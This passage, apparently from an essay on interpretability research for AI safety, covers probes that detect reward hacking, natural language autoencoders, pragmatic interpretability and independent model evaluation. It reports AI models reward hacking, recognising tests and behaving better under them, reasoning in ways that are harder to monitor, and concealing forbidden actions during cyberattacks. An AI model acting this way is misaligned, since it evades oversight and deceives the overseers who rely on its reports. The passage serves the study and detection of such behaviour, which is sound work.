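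Their method also found that the model had become more willing to write fan fiction in which characters relaxing in a pond pass gas and kill the fish, a change no one would have thought to test for. The example is trivial, but a harmful behaviour could be just as unexpected, and this method, unlike persona vectors, does not require someone to name the trait first.

This work succeeds partly because it addresses an easier problem than grokking. The mainline model's training data did not directly indicate when the model would generalize, since every answer in it was correct from the beginning. A preference dataset shows which response the model should move towards, so researchers can often infer the direction of the change from it. They still need to find the relevant examples among hundreds of thousands and work out which will affect behaviour elsewhere.

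Other tools detect misbehaviour as it happens. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and describes detecting it in real time with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal vectors. This can help a developer catch reward hacking during training, before the rewards reinforce it further. However, the signal does not appear before reward hacking begins, and training a probe on examples of reward hacking requires a model that already does it.

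### What laboratories use it for

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to understand fully how neural networks work. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) announced that over the past year the team had moved towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its aims include catching misaligned behaviour during training and deployment, and anticipating how training will affect a model's alignment later.

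One reason to watch a model from the inside is that reading its written reasoning may become a less reliable way to monitor it. Lindsey writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has reported a decline in how well GPT-6 Astra's reasoning can be monitored. AI systems have also carried out cyberattacks on real targets and tried to conceal forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were representing internally when they acted.

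Anthropic already checks models before release with methods that examine their internals. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to describe an internal vector in words and another to reconstruct the vector from the description. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model represented that it was being tested but did not write this in its answer. The training directly rewards accurate reconstruction but not truthful descriptions, so the team checked its main findings with other methods.

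According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce will independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. The agreements cover secure on-site access, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees.

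Nearly all progress measures require access to a model's internal vectors, and most require saved checkpoints. An outside group that sees only the finished model can run ablations but cannot establish when anything changed. The group's independence from developers also matters. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke repeatedly with the startup, Goodfire, in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI was trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire and Anthropic has invested in it, so Goodfire has business ties to two of the developers whose models it might assess.

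### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

Nanda, who had reverse-engineered the mainline model, now leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In December 2025 the team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) why it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer large models. They argue that researchers should work directly on problems that matter for safety and judge their methods by measurable results. Chughtai, a co-author, had earlier extended the progress measures to networks that combine permutations.

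They mainly argue that researchers easily mislead themselves about whether they are making progress. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and got them to reconstruct a model's internal vectors more accurately, but nobody knew how much accuracy was enough or what a given improvement meant for understanding the model. The team learned more from proxy tasks, which are concrete tests chosen because success would be evidence of progress towards the real goal. For example, they had expected classifiers built on sparse features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but these classifiers mostly did not.

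Nanda, Engels and colleagues use a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to show that an incomplete understanding of a model can be useful. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to zero, but the model had also become better at recognizing tests. Anthropic researchers found an internal direction associated with that recognition and subtracted it, without needing to know how the model recognized tests. Misaligned behaviour then appeared at a rate of about 8%.

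The team considers a nearly complete account of a large model to be far out of reach, and attributes the field's practical successes to partial knowledge. It accepts that ambitious work might succeed with more time, and does not argue for stopping it.

In the discussion below the post, one critic objects that scientists rarely know in advance how an important discovery will be useful. Newton and Darwin, the critic argues, could not have justified their work by its expected applications within ten years, and a field that funds only projects with a clear path to impact will miss the discoveries that could solve misalignment instead of reducing it slightly. Another participant replies that most progress comes from small improvements, which can reduce the risk substantially without a complete theory of intelligence.

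*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that if interpretability methods have to beat simpler methods that never look inside the model, the research that survives will be whatever improves the score, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. The essay criticizes natural language autoencoders because nobody can trace which part of an internal vector produced a description, and the description may be invented.

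Work on progress measures gives some support to each side. Restricted loss works even if researchers mistake the pizza method for the clock, so a signal can be useful without a fully correct account of the algorithm. But knowledge of the induction circuit helped Howe find a condition that removed the false alarms for copying, which would have been much harder with only a direction that correlated with copying.

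Forecasting could also serve as a proxy task for comparing persona vectors with fuller accounts of the mechanism. For a trait such as sycophancy, researchers could fine-tune some copies of a model on data that teaches it and others on data that changes the model by a similar amount without teaching it. They would fix the alarm threshold beforehand, save frequent checkpoints, and ask the same large set of questions at each one. A persona vector would pass if the model's activation along it crossed the threshold before the answers changed in the first group and stayed below it in the second. A fuller account of the mechanism would have to forecast better than the persona vector, or keep working when the training data changed.
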